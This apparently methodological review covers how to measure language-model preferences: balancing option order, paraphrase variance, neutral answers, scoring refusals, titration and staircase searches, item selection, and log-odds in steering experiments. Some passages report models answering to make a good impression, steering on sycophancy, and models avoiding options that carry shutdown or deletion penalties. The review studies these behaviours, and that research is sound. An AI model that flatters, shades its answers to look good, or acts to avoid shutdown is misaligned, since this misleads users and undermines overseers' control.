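People who want to make a good impression tend to agree with flattering statements about themselves. Some personality tests therefore ask respondents to choose between statements that sound equally desirable but describe different traits. Most respondents can see that "I keep my promises" looks better than "I get bored easily". "I keep my promises" and "I make friends easily" would be a fairer pair if raters find them about equally desirable.

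Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested pairs of statements matched for desirability on nine models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 statements about the Big Five personality traits on a nine-point scale. An optimisation program then picked 30 pairs, each combining two different traits. It first minimised the largest desirability gap within any pair, then reduced the overall mismatch while balancing the traits. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03.

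Each model answered as 50 invented people with known personalities, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. When the models rated the 60 statements one at a time, the instruction to impress shifted scores in the flattering direction for all five traits in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. Scores from the pairs reflected the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, although most correlations with those personalities stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because each paired questionnaire gave 30 answers instead of 60.

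The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from matching. Okada and colleagues compared matched pairs with single ratings, but not with unmatched pairs, so some of the improvement may have come from the comparative format. Their models also answered on a seven-point scale from one statement to the other, so the size of the effect may differ when the only answers are "A" and "B".

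Matching options on desirability is harder to justify for values than for personality. Keeping promises and being sociable can be equally admirable, but in a choice between honesty and a comfortable lie, desirability is close to what the probe measures. Matching two outcomes on overall goodness would remove the preference along with the bias. A narrower aim is to match how acceptable it sounds to give each answer while keeping the consequences fixed. Even this can change the choice. In the last row of the table of repairs, "deceive the client" became "keep the colleague's secret", which describes a different act if the colleague's plan required an outright lie. Human raters who see both versions can check whether they still describe the same choice.

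### Several wordings for each item

After these repairs, the remaining effect of wording varies from one paraphrase to the next. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the answer scales of opinion questions, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries.

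A researcher can treat an item's paraphrases as a sample from the many ways of asking the same question. Suppose that, after balancing the order, five paraphrases give log-odds of 0.4, 1.1, 1.6, −0.2 and 0.9. The mean is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.69, so the standard error of the mean is 0.69/√5, or 0.31. The 95% interval, based on the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, runs from −0.09 to 1.61. Because the interval includes zero, these five wordings don't firmly establish which option the model prefers, even if each log-odds value is measured exactly.

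When the readings come from sampled answers, the variance of the mean has two parts:

variance of the mean = σ²(wording) / K + σ²(answer) / (K · N)

K is the number of wordings, N is the number of answers to each, and σ²(answer) is about 4 in log-odds when the choice is close. With 100 answers to a single wording, the standard error is 0.72 in this example. Splitting the 100 answers evenly across five wordings, 20 to each, reduces it to 0.37.

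Jotautaitė and colleagues define the probability of an action as a total over all rephrasings of a dilemma, and estimate it by sampling rephrasings at random. This limits how much any one phrasing affects the result. To report the spread for a single item, however, a researcher needs at least two wordings of it, each with the options in both orders.

Using several wordings also lets the researcher choose a convenient one. In the example, the third paraphrase gives a probability of 0.83 and the fourth gives 0.45, so either option could appear to be the favourite. The temptation is particularly strong during item calibration, because the fourth wording makes the item look perfectly close. Calibration should select items for which the preference itself is close, so the researcher should judge an item by its mean over all the wordings and report the spread beside it. Khan and colleagues recommend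 registering the design before collecting data, which here would mean fixing the set of paraphrases in advance.

Averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove a bias that they all share. If option B sounds kinder in every version, the bias w stays in the mean and can't be detected from the spread across paraphrases.

### Stable rankings and shifting probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues report much greater stability. They measured the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini using prompts in seven languages, typing errors, altered punctuation, option labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and rewordings of the question such as "Which of these choices would you select?" The utilities correlated highly across all these versions and changed little when long software-engineering logs came before the question.

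Won and colleagues repeated their 18 dilemmas in English with the eight models that had not locked completely. The probability of choosing a given side differed between Korean and English by about 0.20 on average, and by 0.15 to 0.26 depending on the model. Each model's preferred side changed on two to six dilemmas. Sampling error explains less than half of the average shift, because two sets of 40 answers to an evenly balanced item would differ by only about 0.09 on average. Some differences between models held in both languages. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 remained less extreme than Claude Haiku 4.5.

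These results are compatible, partly because changes of scale don't affect a correlation. If a translation doubled every utility, the correlation would be 1, but a choice probability of 0.73 would become 0.88. Won and colleagues did find that most models were more extreme in English. But a change of scale can't move a choice probability across 0.5, so the switched dilemmas need another explanation.

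The range of the outcomes also matters. The list used by Mazeika and colleagues includes both a free kayak and a devastating asteroid impact, which a model is likely to rank the same way in any language. Suppose the utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 under each of two wordings and correlate at 0.95. If two options are exactly level under one wording, the log-odds between them under the other have a standard deviation of

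3 · √(2 · (1 − 0.95²)) = 1.32

About a third of such items would therefore move from 0.5 to below 0.21 or above 0.79. This is acceptable for a broad ranking, but a study that tracks the probabilities of close items should keep the language and wording fixed or measure their effect.

Translating a prompt may also change how often the model reasons before answering. In a separate test with reasoning available, Opus reasoned before 150 of 717 answers in Korean and 562 of 720 in English. The English prompts were also shorter, with a median of 144 tokens compared with 221 for the Korean ones, so Won and colleagues don't attribute the difference to language alone.

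### Adding a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate whether it preferred saving a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the average ratings formed a ranking of countries, as in the earlier work of Mazeika and colleagues. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair, so each country scored exactly 0.50.

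Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced format largely created the ranking. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have weak preferences but avoid stating them when it can, since "No preference" is the most socially acceptable answer to a question about the worth of different nationalities. This midpoint option also saturated the probe, because GPT-4o chose it every time. Reading the token probabilities would help, since the ratio between the answers on either side of the midpoint may still favour one country.

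In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as extra answers. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. The researchers also ranked the values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas and correlated this ranking with the one from the direct comparisons, leaving neutral answers out of both. The rankings agreed better when models could answer neutrally only in the direct comparisons than when they had to pick a side every time. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could answer neutrally in the dilemmas too, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below.

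The rise suggests that neutral answers can filter out weak preferences, while the fall shows the harm in discarding too many pairs. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that answers neutrally on 90% of them leaves only 12. Connecting 16 values into a single ranking takes at least 15.

A forced choice keeps those comparisons, and it fits situations where a model must act one way or the other. When the researcher reads probabilities, a choice probability near 0.5 can also express indifference without a neutral option, although a position-locked model can produce the same average. The main argument against forcing a choice is that the way the model breaks a tie may look like a value. A forced choice also hides whether the model accepts both options. Jotautaitė and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity option over others but agreed with it comparatively often when it was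 the only one offered.

Running both formats on the same items helps test whether a neutral answer expresses indifference. If it does, items that get many neutral answers should have a forced-choice v near zero. A large and consistent v on those items would suggest that the model answers neutrally even when it has a preference.

### Scoring refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes decline to answer even without a neutral option, and how often they do so can depend on their instructions. Opus 4.8 refused 74 of 720 forced choices (10.3%) through Anthropic's API with reasoning off. It objected that a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation, or that it was not entitled to decide. It never refused through the subscription command-line client. In another API test, adding an agent-style system prompt reduced refusals from 85 in 720 to zero.

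If 40 requests produce 20 choices of x, 10 of y and 10 refusals, the score for x depends on how the researcher counts the refusals.

| Method | Result | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.67 for x | Assumes the refusals would have split like the other answers |
| Half a vote each | 0.625 for x | Makes refusing look like indifference |
| Third category | 0.50 for x, 0.25 for y, 0.25 refused | Gives no single choice probability for the usual scale models |

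Won and colleagues dropped the refusals. This has little effect when refusals are rare and evenly spread, but it can undo the counterbalancing if the model refuses more often in one order. For example, a model with no preference and b = 2 picks x with probability 0.88 when x comes first and 0.12 when x comes second. If it gets 20 requests in each order and refuses half of those in which x comes second, pooling the 30 answers gives x a share of 0.63. Computing x's share in each order and averaging the two gives 0.50.

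Counting each refusal as half a vote for each option can hide saturation. If a model refuses 10.3% of the time and otherwise always picks x, x gets a share of 0.95, so the item falls below Kang's 0.99 cutoff even though the model never picked the other option.

A third category avoids both problems and lets the researcher calculate limits by assigning all the refusals first to y and then to x. In the example with 40 requests, the limits are 0.50 and 0.75. The same calculation works for unreadable answers. Lee and colleagues dropped 11 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 218 dilemmas because they could not parse both answers. Gemini's rate of two noes was 0.063 on the rest, but it could be from 0.060 to 0.110 on the full set, and the upper limit equals the rate for Llama-3.1-70B.

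The researcher has to identify refusals correctly before scoring them. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or evaded the question in 26 of 40 answers to one dilemma, and the loose parser created a false lock by taking letters from those replies. Won and colleagues now count a response as a choice only if it begins with "A" or "B". That rule could still misread a refusal that begins "A single letter cannot settle this", so requiring the letter to stand alone is safer.

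## Adjusting and selecting items until the choice is close

Balancing the order and matching the wording remove biases, but a choice can stay lopsided because the model strongly prefers one option. The researcher then has to change what the options offer. When an option contains an amount, such as the 3,000 dollars offered against the car, the researcher can titrate it, raising or lowering it step by step until the model switches. A choice between privacy and honesty has no amount to adjust, so the researcher collects many pairs and keeps those where the model's choice is close.

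### Titrating one quantity

The quantity being adjusted should matter to the choice, and increasing it should always make the option better or always make it worse. Sums of money, numbers of people helped, chances of success and hours of work usually qualify. The quantity also needs enough range. A chance of success can't exceed 1, so the model may never switch its choice, whereas a sum of money can be increased tenfold repeatedly. For money and numbers of people, multiplying by a constant factor is better than adding a constant amount, because going from 10 to 20 people usually matters more than going from 1,010 to 1,020.

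Suppose a model has to choose between a new well for a village and a vaccination programme that protects N children from measles. The researcher tries five values of N, shows each version with the two options in each order equally often, and finds these probabilities of choosing the programme.

| Children protected | Choice probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.06 | 1 to 16 | −2.8 |
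| 30 | 0.20 | 1 to 4 | −1.4 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.4 |
| 240 | 0.94 | 16 to 1 | 2.8 |

An S-shaped logistic curve fits them:

log-odds of choosing the programme = k · ln(N / N₀)

with N₀ = 60 and k = 2. N₀ is the indifference point, the number of children at which the model chooses each option half the time. The slope k shows how sharply the choice responds to N. With k = 2, doubling N multiplies the odds by 2², or 4. With k = 0.5, the same change in the odds would take sixteen times as many children.

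The slope also shows how precisely the researcher has to set N. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) measures the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a driver can reliably detect, as the distance from the 0.5 point to the points at 0.25 and 0.75. In the vaccination example, those points are about 35 and 104 children, so any N between them gives a fairly close choice. When Liang and Acuna mixed a male and a female cue in varying proportions, a gender bias shifted the indifference point away from an even mix.

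If the provider returns only text, the researcher fits the curve to counts of answers. Suppose the model answers 40 times at each of five values, and 2, 8, 20, 32 and 38 of those answers favour the programme. Logistic regression gives an indifference point of 60 and a slope of 2.07, with 95% intervals of about 50 to 72 and 1.5 to 2.6. The 200 answers therefore estimate the indifference point to within about 20%.

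Some curves level off before they reach 0 or 1. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives the standard formula for this case:

p(t) = γ + (1 − γ − κ) · F((t − α) / β)

Here t is the quantity or its logarithm, F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, α is the threshold, and β sets how gradually the curve rises. The probability runs from a floor of γ to a ceiling of 1 − κ. If a model picks the well 10% of the time however many children the programme protects, κ is 0.1. With γ = 0, the probability at the threshold is 0.45, so the researcher has to solve for the value at which p is 0.5 instead of reporting α.

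With position bias, the switching point depends on the order of the options. With b = 1 in the vaccination example, the model switches at about 36 children when the programme comes first and at about 99 when it comes second. The geometric mean of these points is 60, the correct indifference point, while the arithmetic mean is 68. Averaging the two choice probabilities at each N also gives a switching point of 60, but it lowers the slope there from 2 to about 1.6.

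### Prices for waiting, walking and pain

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, ran a full titration on six models. Each model acted as a user's assistant and answered "Yes" or "No" to offers such as a partial refund for waiting another 60 minutes for an appointment. The researchers tried 100 sums from 0.10 to 1,000 euros, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and repeated the experiment five times at temperature 1.0. They fitted a logistic curve to the answers and defined a model's price as the sum it accepted half the time. For the hour's wait, the price was 0.20 euros for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.32 for GPT-4o and 11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

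Refitting the curve to 2,000 random resamples of the answers gave GPT-4o's price a standard deviation of only 0.3 euros. This excludes the effect of wording, which was much larger. GPT-4o's price fell to 2.49 euros when the user asked in the first person and rose to 10.88 when the prompt was in Dutch. Llama 3.3 70B's price went from 0.96 euros in English to more than 1,000 in Chinese. A sum that makes the choice close in one wording can push its probability near 0 or 1 in another, so the researcher should adjust the sum using the same wordings as the final measurement. Because the format is yes-or-no, any bias towards either answer also shifts the price.

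When several quantities matter, the researcher can vary them together. Reusens and colleagues varied the price and six other features across their 240 pairs of hotel rooms and fitted all the effects at once. Dividing the effect of a harbour view by the effect of one extra dollar on the bill gives the price rise that would cancel out the view, which is an indifference point found without a separate titration. For some small models, the fit implied a preference for higher prices, so no such price rise existed.

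### Finding the switch with a staircase

A staircase needs fewer queries than a fixed grid, which places many of them far from the point where the choice switches. In the vaccination example, the researcher raises N while the model chooses the well, lowers it while the model chooses the programme, and halves the step each time the choice switches. On a logarithmic scale, halving the step means taking the square root of the factor, so a factor of 4 becomes 2, then 1.41, then 1.19. The log-odds in this table come from token probabilities, averaged over both orders.

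| Reading | Children | Log-odds of the programme | Choice | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −5.4 | Well | Multiply by 4 |
| 2 | 16 | −2.6 | Well | Multiply by 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.1 | Programme (switch) | Divide by 2 |
| 4 | 32 | −1.3 | Well (switch) | Multiply by 1.41 |
| 5 | 45 | −0.6 | Well | Multiply by 1.41 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.1 | Programme (switch) | Divide by 1.19 |
| 7 | 54 | −0.2 | Well (switch) | Stop |

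The indifference point must lie between 54 and 64 children. Linear interpolation between the unrounded log-odds at those two values, using the logarithm of N, puts it at 60. The researcher can reuse the reading at 64, so the search takes six different versions of the item.

Binary search works in a similar way, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the switch. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses it to find the delayed reward that a model values as much as an immediate one, and then converts the result into a discount rate. Under the usual hyperbolic formula, the rate is

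(delayed reward / immediate reward − 1) / delay

A model that is indifferent between 50 dollars now and 75 dollars in 100 days has a rate of 0.005 per day.

Token probabilities keep chance out of these searches, but a single sampled answer can send them in the wrong direction. At 32 children, the model in the example picks the programme 22% of the time. If it did so on the fourth reading, the staircase would continue down, away from the indifference point. Near 60 children, a sampled answer is almost a coin toss, and each accidental switch halves the step again. The staircase may then need many small steps to correct an early mistake. Taking the majority of several answers at each value reduces this risk.

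### Letting all the answers choose the next value

Adaptive methods from psychophysics use all the answers so far. A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over possible indifference points and slopes. After each answer, it updates the distribution and picks the next value of the quantity to give the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

*ALINE* (2025) compares a system trained to choose queries in this way with existing methods, including QUEST+. When estimating the threshold and slope, ALINE clustered its queries near the estimated threshold, and its errors were similar to those of the other methods. QUEST+ did less well when the goal was to estimate the floor and ceiling, because it still chose queries mainly for the threshold and slope. A researcher who suspects that a model's curve levels off before 0 or 1 should therefore deliberately include some extreme values.

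Probabilistic bisection is simpler because it keeps a distribution over only the threshold and always queries the median. Suppose the researcher assumes each answer points toward the threshold 70% of the time. If the model picks the well at the median, the values above the median receive a total probability of 0.7 and those below it 0.3. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to set the strength of an intervention on a model's activations, because the quality of individual responses varied too much for exact calibration. For preference items, assuming 70% would make the method overconfident near the indifference point, where answers point toward the threshold little more than half the time.

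### Titrations without a clear switch

A model may never switch within the chosen range. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject compensation for a one-hour delay on behalf of users from 193 countries. They tried 49 offers from 1 to 25 dollars and recorded any fitted switch outside that range as 1 or 25. Under one wording, Mistral-Large-3 received a value of 25 dollars for every country. Under the other two, its continent averages ranged from about 9 to 18 dollars. Because 25 is the upper limit of the range, the uniform result can't be used to compare countries. Cedro and colleagues instead list such prices as below 0.10 or above 1,000 euros, so readers can see that the titration found only a limit.

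Extending the fitted curve beyond the tested range is also unreliable. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had eight models play a game in which picking the number 3 earned the most points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, and in a sixth, picking 2 earned free time. The penalty or reward varied in intensity from 0 to 10, with 50 answers collected at each intensity. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and the fitted switch away from 3 fell between 0 and 10 in only 15 of those. When the penalty was a loss of computing capacity, GPT-5's share of 3s varied by only 0.06 over the whole scale, yet the fit placed the switch at 16.4.

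A model can also switch all at once. Claude Opus 4.1 always picked 3 when the intensity of deletion was 0 and never when it was 1 or higher. The reported switching point of 0.50 is the midpoint of that gap. Such data have no best-fitting finite slope, for the same reason that a unanimous item has no finite utility gap. The researcher needs to test finer steps between the last value before the switch and the first one after it.

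### Ladders that do not rise steadily

A titration assumes that improving an option never makes the model less likely to choose it. If the choice probability dips as the option improves, it may cross 0.5 several times. Suppose the probabilities at seven successive steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. They cross 0.5 near steps 2.5, 3.7 and 4.5. A staircase from the bottom will settle near 2.5 and one from the top near 4.5, while a logistic fit will give a single point in between. Running a staircase from each end can reveal the problem with little extra computation. In experiments by Cedro and colleagues, some models tended to reject rewards of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 euros, so avoiding round numbers also helps.

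In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested how often models' choices follow a ladder of improving options. They selected outcomes from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. GPT-5.5 checked the 146 ladders, and the researchers kept 100 on which it ranked all seven steps correctly, chose the better of two steps at least 95% of the time, and did not find strong evidence that the steps changed something other than the intended property.

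They compared every step with the same 30 statements, collecting 20 answers per pair at temperature 0, ten in each order. This gave 3,000 seven-point curves per model. A curve passed if the share of choices for the ladder's option never fell from one step to the next. They also tested each curve for a statistically significant rise.

| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall (%) | Curves with a significant rise (%) |
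|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 76.0 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.1 | 58.0 |

Across all 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. Confusion about the ladders cannot explain the failures, because when models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

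However, a curve fails this test if it has a single dip, even one far from 0.5 that would not disturb a titration. Temperature 0 also magnifies small dips: if the log-odds fall from 0.1 to −0.1 in both orders, the share of choices drops from 1 to 0. So the failure rate probably overstates how many curves have several distinct indifference points.

Flat curves can pass the test. A share that stays at 0 or 1 through all seven steps never falls, so its curve counts as coherent even though it has no indifference point. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rise significantly, so at least 22% passed without a detectable rise. Ajayi and colleagues describe Opus 4.6's average curve as notably flat. They excluded cases for lack of variation only from a separate test of how well the steps predict held-out choices, and this affected just three combinations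 of ladder and model.

Flat curves may also explain some of the apparent benefit of reasoning, since fewer curves rose significantly in all three GPT-5.4 models when reasoning was on. They cannot explain all of it in Nano. With reasoning, 23.2% of Nano's curves had no significant rise, so at least 35.0% both passed and rose significantly. Without reasoning, at most 25.3% did. For Mini and the full-size GPT-5.4, the published percentages do not establish whether flat curves explain the whole benefit.

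For titration, a more useful figure would be the share of curves that start below 0.5, end above it and cross it only once. The ladders also differ from most titrations because they vary the quality of an outcome, and the researchers excluded items that differed only in a sum of money. Cedro and colleagues found sharp, steadily rising boundaries in most of their money experiments, so the failure rates for ladders may not apply to experiments that vary money.

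### Selecting close pairs with fitted utilities

When a study has a large pool of options, the researcher needs a way to estimate which pairs are close without testing them all. The active-learning algorithm of Mazeika and colleagues estimates this from fitted utilities.

1. Draw random pairs so that every outcome appears in the same number of comparisons, query the model and fit Thurstone's model to its choices.

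2. For every pair not yet queried, compute the gap between the two fitted mean utilities. Also add up how many comparisons the two outcomes have had so far.

3. Choose a random batch from the pairs with both a small gap and few comparisons. If too few pairs qualify, loosen the cutoffs, then fill any remaining places at random.

4. Query the new pairs, refit the model and return to step 2.

With the same number of queries, this procedure gave more accurate results than random sampling. Once the fit places a kayak far below a fall in global poverty, comparing them again adds little, while comparing two neighbours in the ranking helps determine their order. The algorithm is designed to rank all the outcomes accurately, but the researcher can also use its final fit to list pairs that are likely to be close.

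The researcher still has to query those pairs in both orders and look at the two readings separately. A position-locked pair has a pooled share of 0.5, which pulls the two fitted utilities together and makes the pair look close. Won and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they asked Claude Opus 4.8 about eight matters of taste, such as the name of a café. The model's extremity was only 0.03, which could mean either indifference or position lock.

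### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, select items by querying several models. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, measures abilities and safety behaviour, so a model passes or fails an item instead of choosing between two options. The probability of a pass follows the Rasch model:

P(pass) = σ(θ − β)

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the language model's ability θ in place of one option's utility and the item's difficulty β in place of the other's. When θ and β are equal, the pass rate is 0.5.

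To build a bank of items, the researchers tested each candidate 40 times on each of nine reference models. They kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. Filtering by the average pass rate would let in useless items. For example, if eight models always pass an item and the ninth always fails, the average is 89%, which is not extreme, but the item is saturated for all nine.

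A new model first answers items from the bank. After each item, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item with the most Fisher information, a measure of how precisely one more answer would pin down that ability. If the model falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search creates new items by adding features that make a basic task harder, such as a length limit on a piece of writing. The search scores each item by

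1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where p is the pass rate. The score is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.4 at 0.8, and 0 at either extreme. When items are too easy the search tends to add more features, and when they are too hard it adds fewer. It also returns more often to tasks and features that have already produced close items.

For preferences, the search procedure should be easier to reuse across models than the item bank. A hard exam question tends to be hard for most models, but two models can have opposite preferences, so one difficulty value per item cannot predict how close the choice is for both. An item that is close for a reference model may have a choice probability near 0 or 1 for the model under study. Reference models can help a researcher discard unpromising items, but the final selection has to use answers from the model under study.

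### Measuring the selected items again

Some items look close only by chance. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 items, each offering a safer and a riskier option. The model picks the safer option with probability 0.5 on 100 of them and 0.8 on the other 900. The researcher samples ten answers per item and keeps every item on which the model picks the safer option four to six times. About 66 of the first group and 108 of the second will qualify, so most of the selected items are not close.

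In the answers used for selection, the average share for the safer option is 0.54. When the researcher asks the same 174 items again, the average rises to about 0.69, although the model has not changed. This is regression to the mean. If the researcher had fine-tuned the model between the two measurements, the rise would look like an effect of the training.

If half of the 900 items leaned each way, the average would stay at 0.5 and the drift would be harder to notice. Individual items would still move away from 0.5, some up and some down, so the researcher would have fewer close items than expected.

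Collecting more answers per item during selection reduces the problem. With 40 answers per item and the same 40% and 60% cutoffs, about 85 of the 100 indifferent items qualify, along with only about 3 of the other 900. Even so, the researcher should select items on one set of answers and measure them on another. A study of fine-tuning needs three sets: one to select the items, a fresh one from the original model as the baseline, and one from the fine-tuned model. If the researcher drops items because the baseline answers show they are not close, those answers have become part of the selection, and the remaining items need a new baseline.

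The same rule applies to titration. In the vaccination example, the 95% interval for the indifference point ran from 50 to 72 children. The probability of choosing the programme at 60 children is 0.41 if the true value is 72 and 0.59 if it is 50. The researcher should fix N at 60, collect new answers and report whatever choice probability they give.

Even when choice probabilities are computed from token probabilities, an item's wording can make the choice look close by chance. The researcher should therefore select items using some of the planned paraphrases and measure them using the others.

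Items selected for a pass rate near 0.5 can turn out easier or harder than intended. For each of the nine reference models, Wang and colleagues searched for items that the model passed about half the time, then estimated the items' difficulty from the answers of all nine. The average predicted pass rate was usually close to 0.5, but for particular models and categories it ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. These differences are partly due to chance and partly due to the Rasch model fitting some models' answers poorly.

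To test whether fitted utilities predict new choices, researchers need to hold back whole pairs. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to one set of choices and required at least 85% accuracy on held-out pairs before they used the rankings in a separate writing task. Ajayi and colleagues assigned all 20 answers to a pair to either the fitting set or the test set. At temperature 0, repeated answers to the same prompt are nearly identical, so splitting them between the two sets would mean testing the utilities on almost the same data used to fit them.

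## Reading saturated items in log-odds

Some saturated items have to stay in a study even after item calibration. A researcher may need a particular choice, or fine-tuning may have pushed a formerly close item to 0.999. If token probabilities are available, researchers can still measure a change on such an item, because the less likely letter's probability can rise or fall by a large factor while the other letter's stays near 1.

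### The same shift at different baselines

Suppose an intervention changes the log-odds of choosing x by one unit on every item. The table shows what happens to the choice probability.

| Starting probability | Starting log-odds | Change after +1 | Change after −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | +0.006 | −0.017 |
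| 0.999 | 6.9 | +0.0006 | −0.0017 |

Token probabilities can reveal even the smallest of these changes. At a baseline of 0.99, for example, the upward shift lowers the less likely letter's probability from 0.010 to 0.0037. An experimenter who only sampled answers would need about 2,700 samples before the intervention and another 2,700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop.

Log-odds don't show how much the model's behaviour changes. At the 0.99 baseline, a one-unit rise in log-odds changes about six answers in a thousand. A study of how a model will behave in practice should therefore also report the change in probability.

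### Logit differences in steering experiments

Much of the experience with the log-odds scale comes from steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as sycophancy. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer, which equals the log-odds of choosing the trait answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the average at each strength. They called the slope steerability, and it measures the change in log-odds per unit of steering.

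Earlier work used the rescaled probability of the answer. The logit difference ranks answers in the same order, but Tan and colleagues expected it to be closer to linear in the activations because it leaves out the conversion to probabilities.

On several question sets, steering moved almost half of the questions in the wrong direction, partly because the vectors worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No". If steering raises the preference for the desired answer by δ and the pull towards "A" by β, the log-odds of the desired answer change by δ + β when it is option A and by δ − β when it is option B. If β is larger than δ, half of a balanced question set would appear to move the wrong way. Measuring every question under both label assignments and averaging the two changes in log-odds would isolate δ.

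Later studies adopted the measure. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed the change in logit difference for each question and reported the share of questions on which the difference fell. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used the measure to test whether a vector learned on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model could steer a 9-billion-parameter one. On most tasks, the logit differences produced by the transferred vector correlated highly with those from a vector learned on the larger model.

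Nobody has established how large a change in log-odds has to be to matter. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts steering as effective if the logit difference moves by at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but says it is uncertain how large a shift is needed for a real change in behaviour. A shift of 0.2 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.55, but raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.992.

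### How the choice of items changes the apparent effect

An average change in probability depends on where the items start. Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the log-odds of every item. Items at 0.5 gain 0.38 in probability, and items at 0.99 gain 0.009. If 80% of the items start at 0.5 and the rest at 0.99, the average gain is 0.31. With the proportions reversed it is 0.08, so the same intervention looks almost four times weaker.

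Unequal baselines can also make an intervention look selective. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked models to judge whether actions were acceptable, either by a rule or by their consequences. Shi measured log-odds because the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the benchmark questions. In one test, Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B on ten pairs of questions for which the rule and the consequences supported opposite answers. Correct answers to the rule questions rose from four to seven. No answers to the consequence questions changed, but their log-odds shifted by 2.61 on average, about as much as those of the rule questions.

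Shi attributes the unchanged answers to a ceiling effect, but also concludes that the vector acts differently on the two kinds of question and does not simply push towards "acceptable". The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because a uniform push would produce the same pattern if the consequence questions started further from 0.5. A uniform shift of 2.61 in log-odds takes a probability of 0.1 to 0.60, which changes the answer, but takes 0.01 only to 0.12. Ten questions of each kind are too few to tell which explanation is right.

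### Raising a task the model already likes

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B's choice of which task to carry out in each of 150 pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and steered each task in turn. When they steered both tasks at once, in opposite directions, they could make the model choose either one almost every time.

When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the preference vector from just one of them could stop the model from choosing it, but adding the vector to just one raised its share only slightly, leaving it near 0.5. Gilg and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as saturation, because the model already valued most of these tasks highly.

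This saturation is different from that of a choice probability near 1. Suppose steering adds δ to the utility of whichever task is steered, and the gap between the two tasks is v. Steering each in turn gives an average share of

½ [σ(v + δ) + σ(−v + δ)]

With v = 5, the share is 0.56 for δ = 3 and 0.44 for δ = −3. The two effects are equal in size for any v, so saturation would weaken both equally. The lopsided result implies that adding the vector raised a task's utility less than subtracting the vector lowered it. Converting the shares to log-odds would not recover the missing effect, because adding the vector hardly changed the utility itself.

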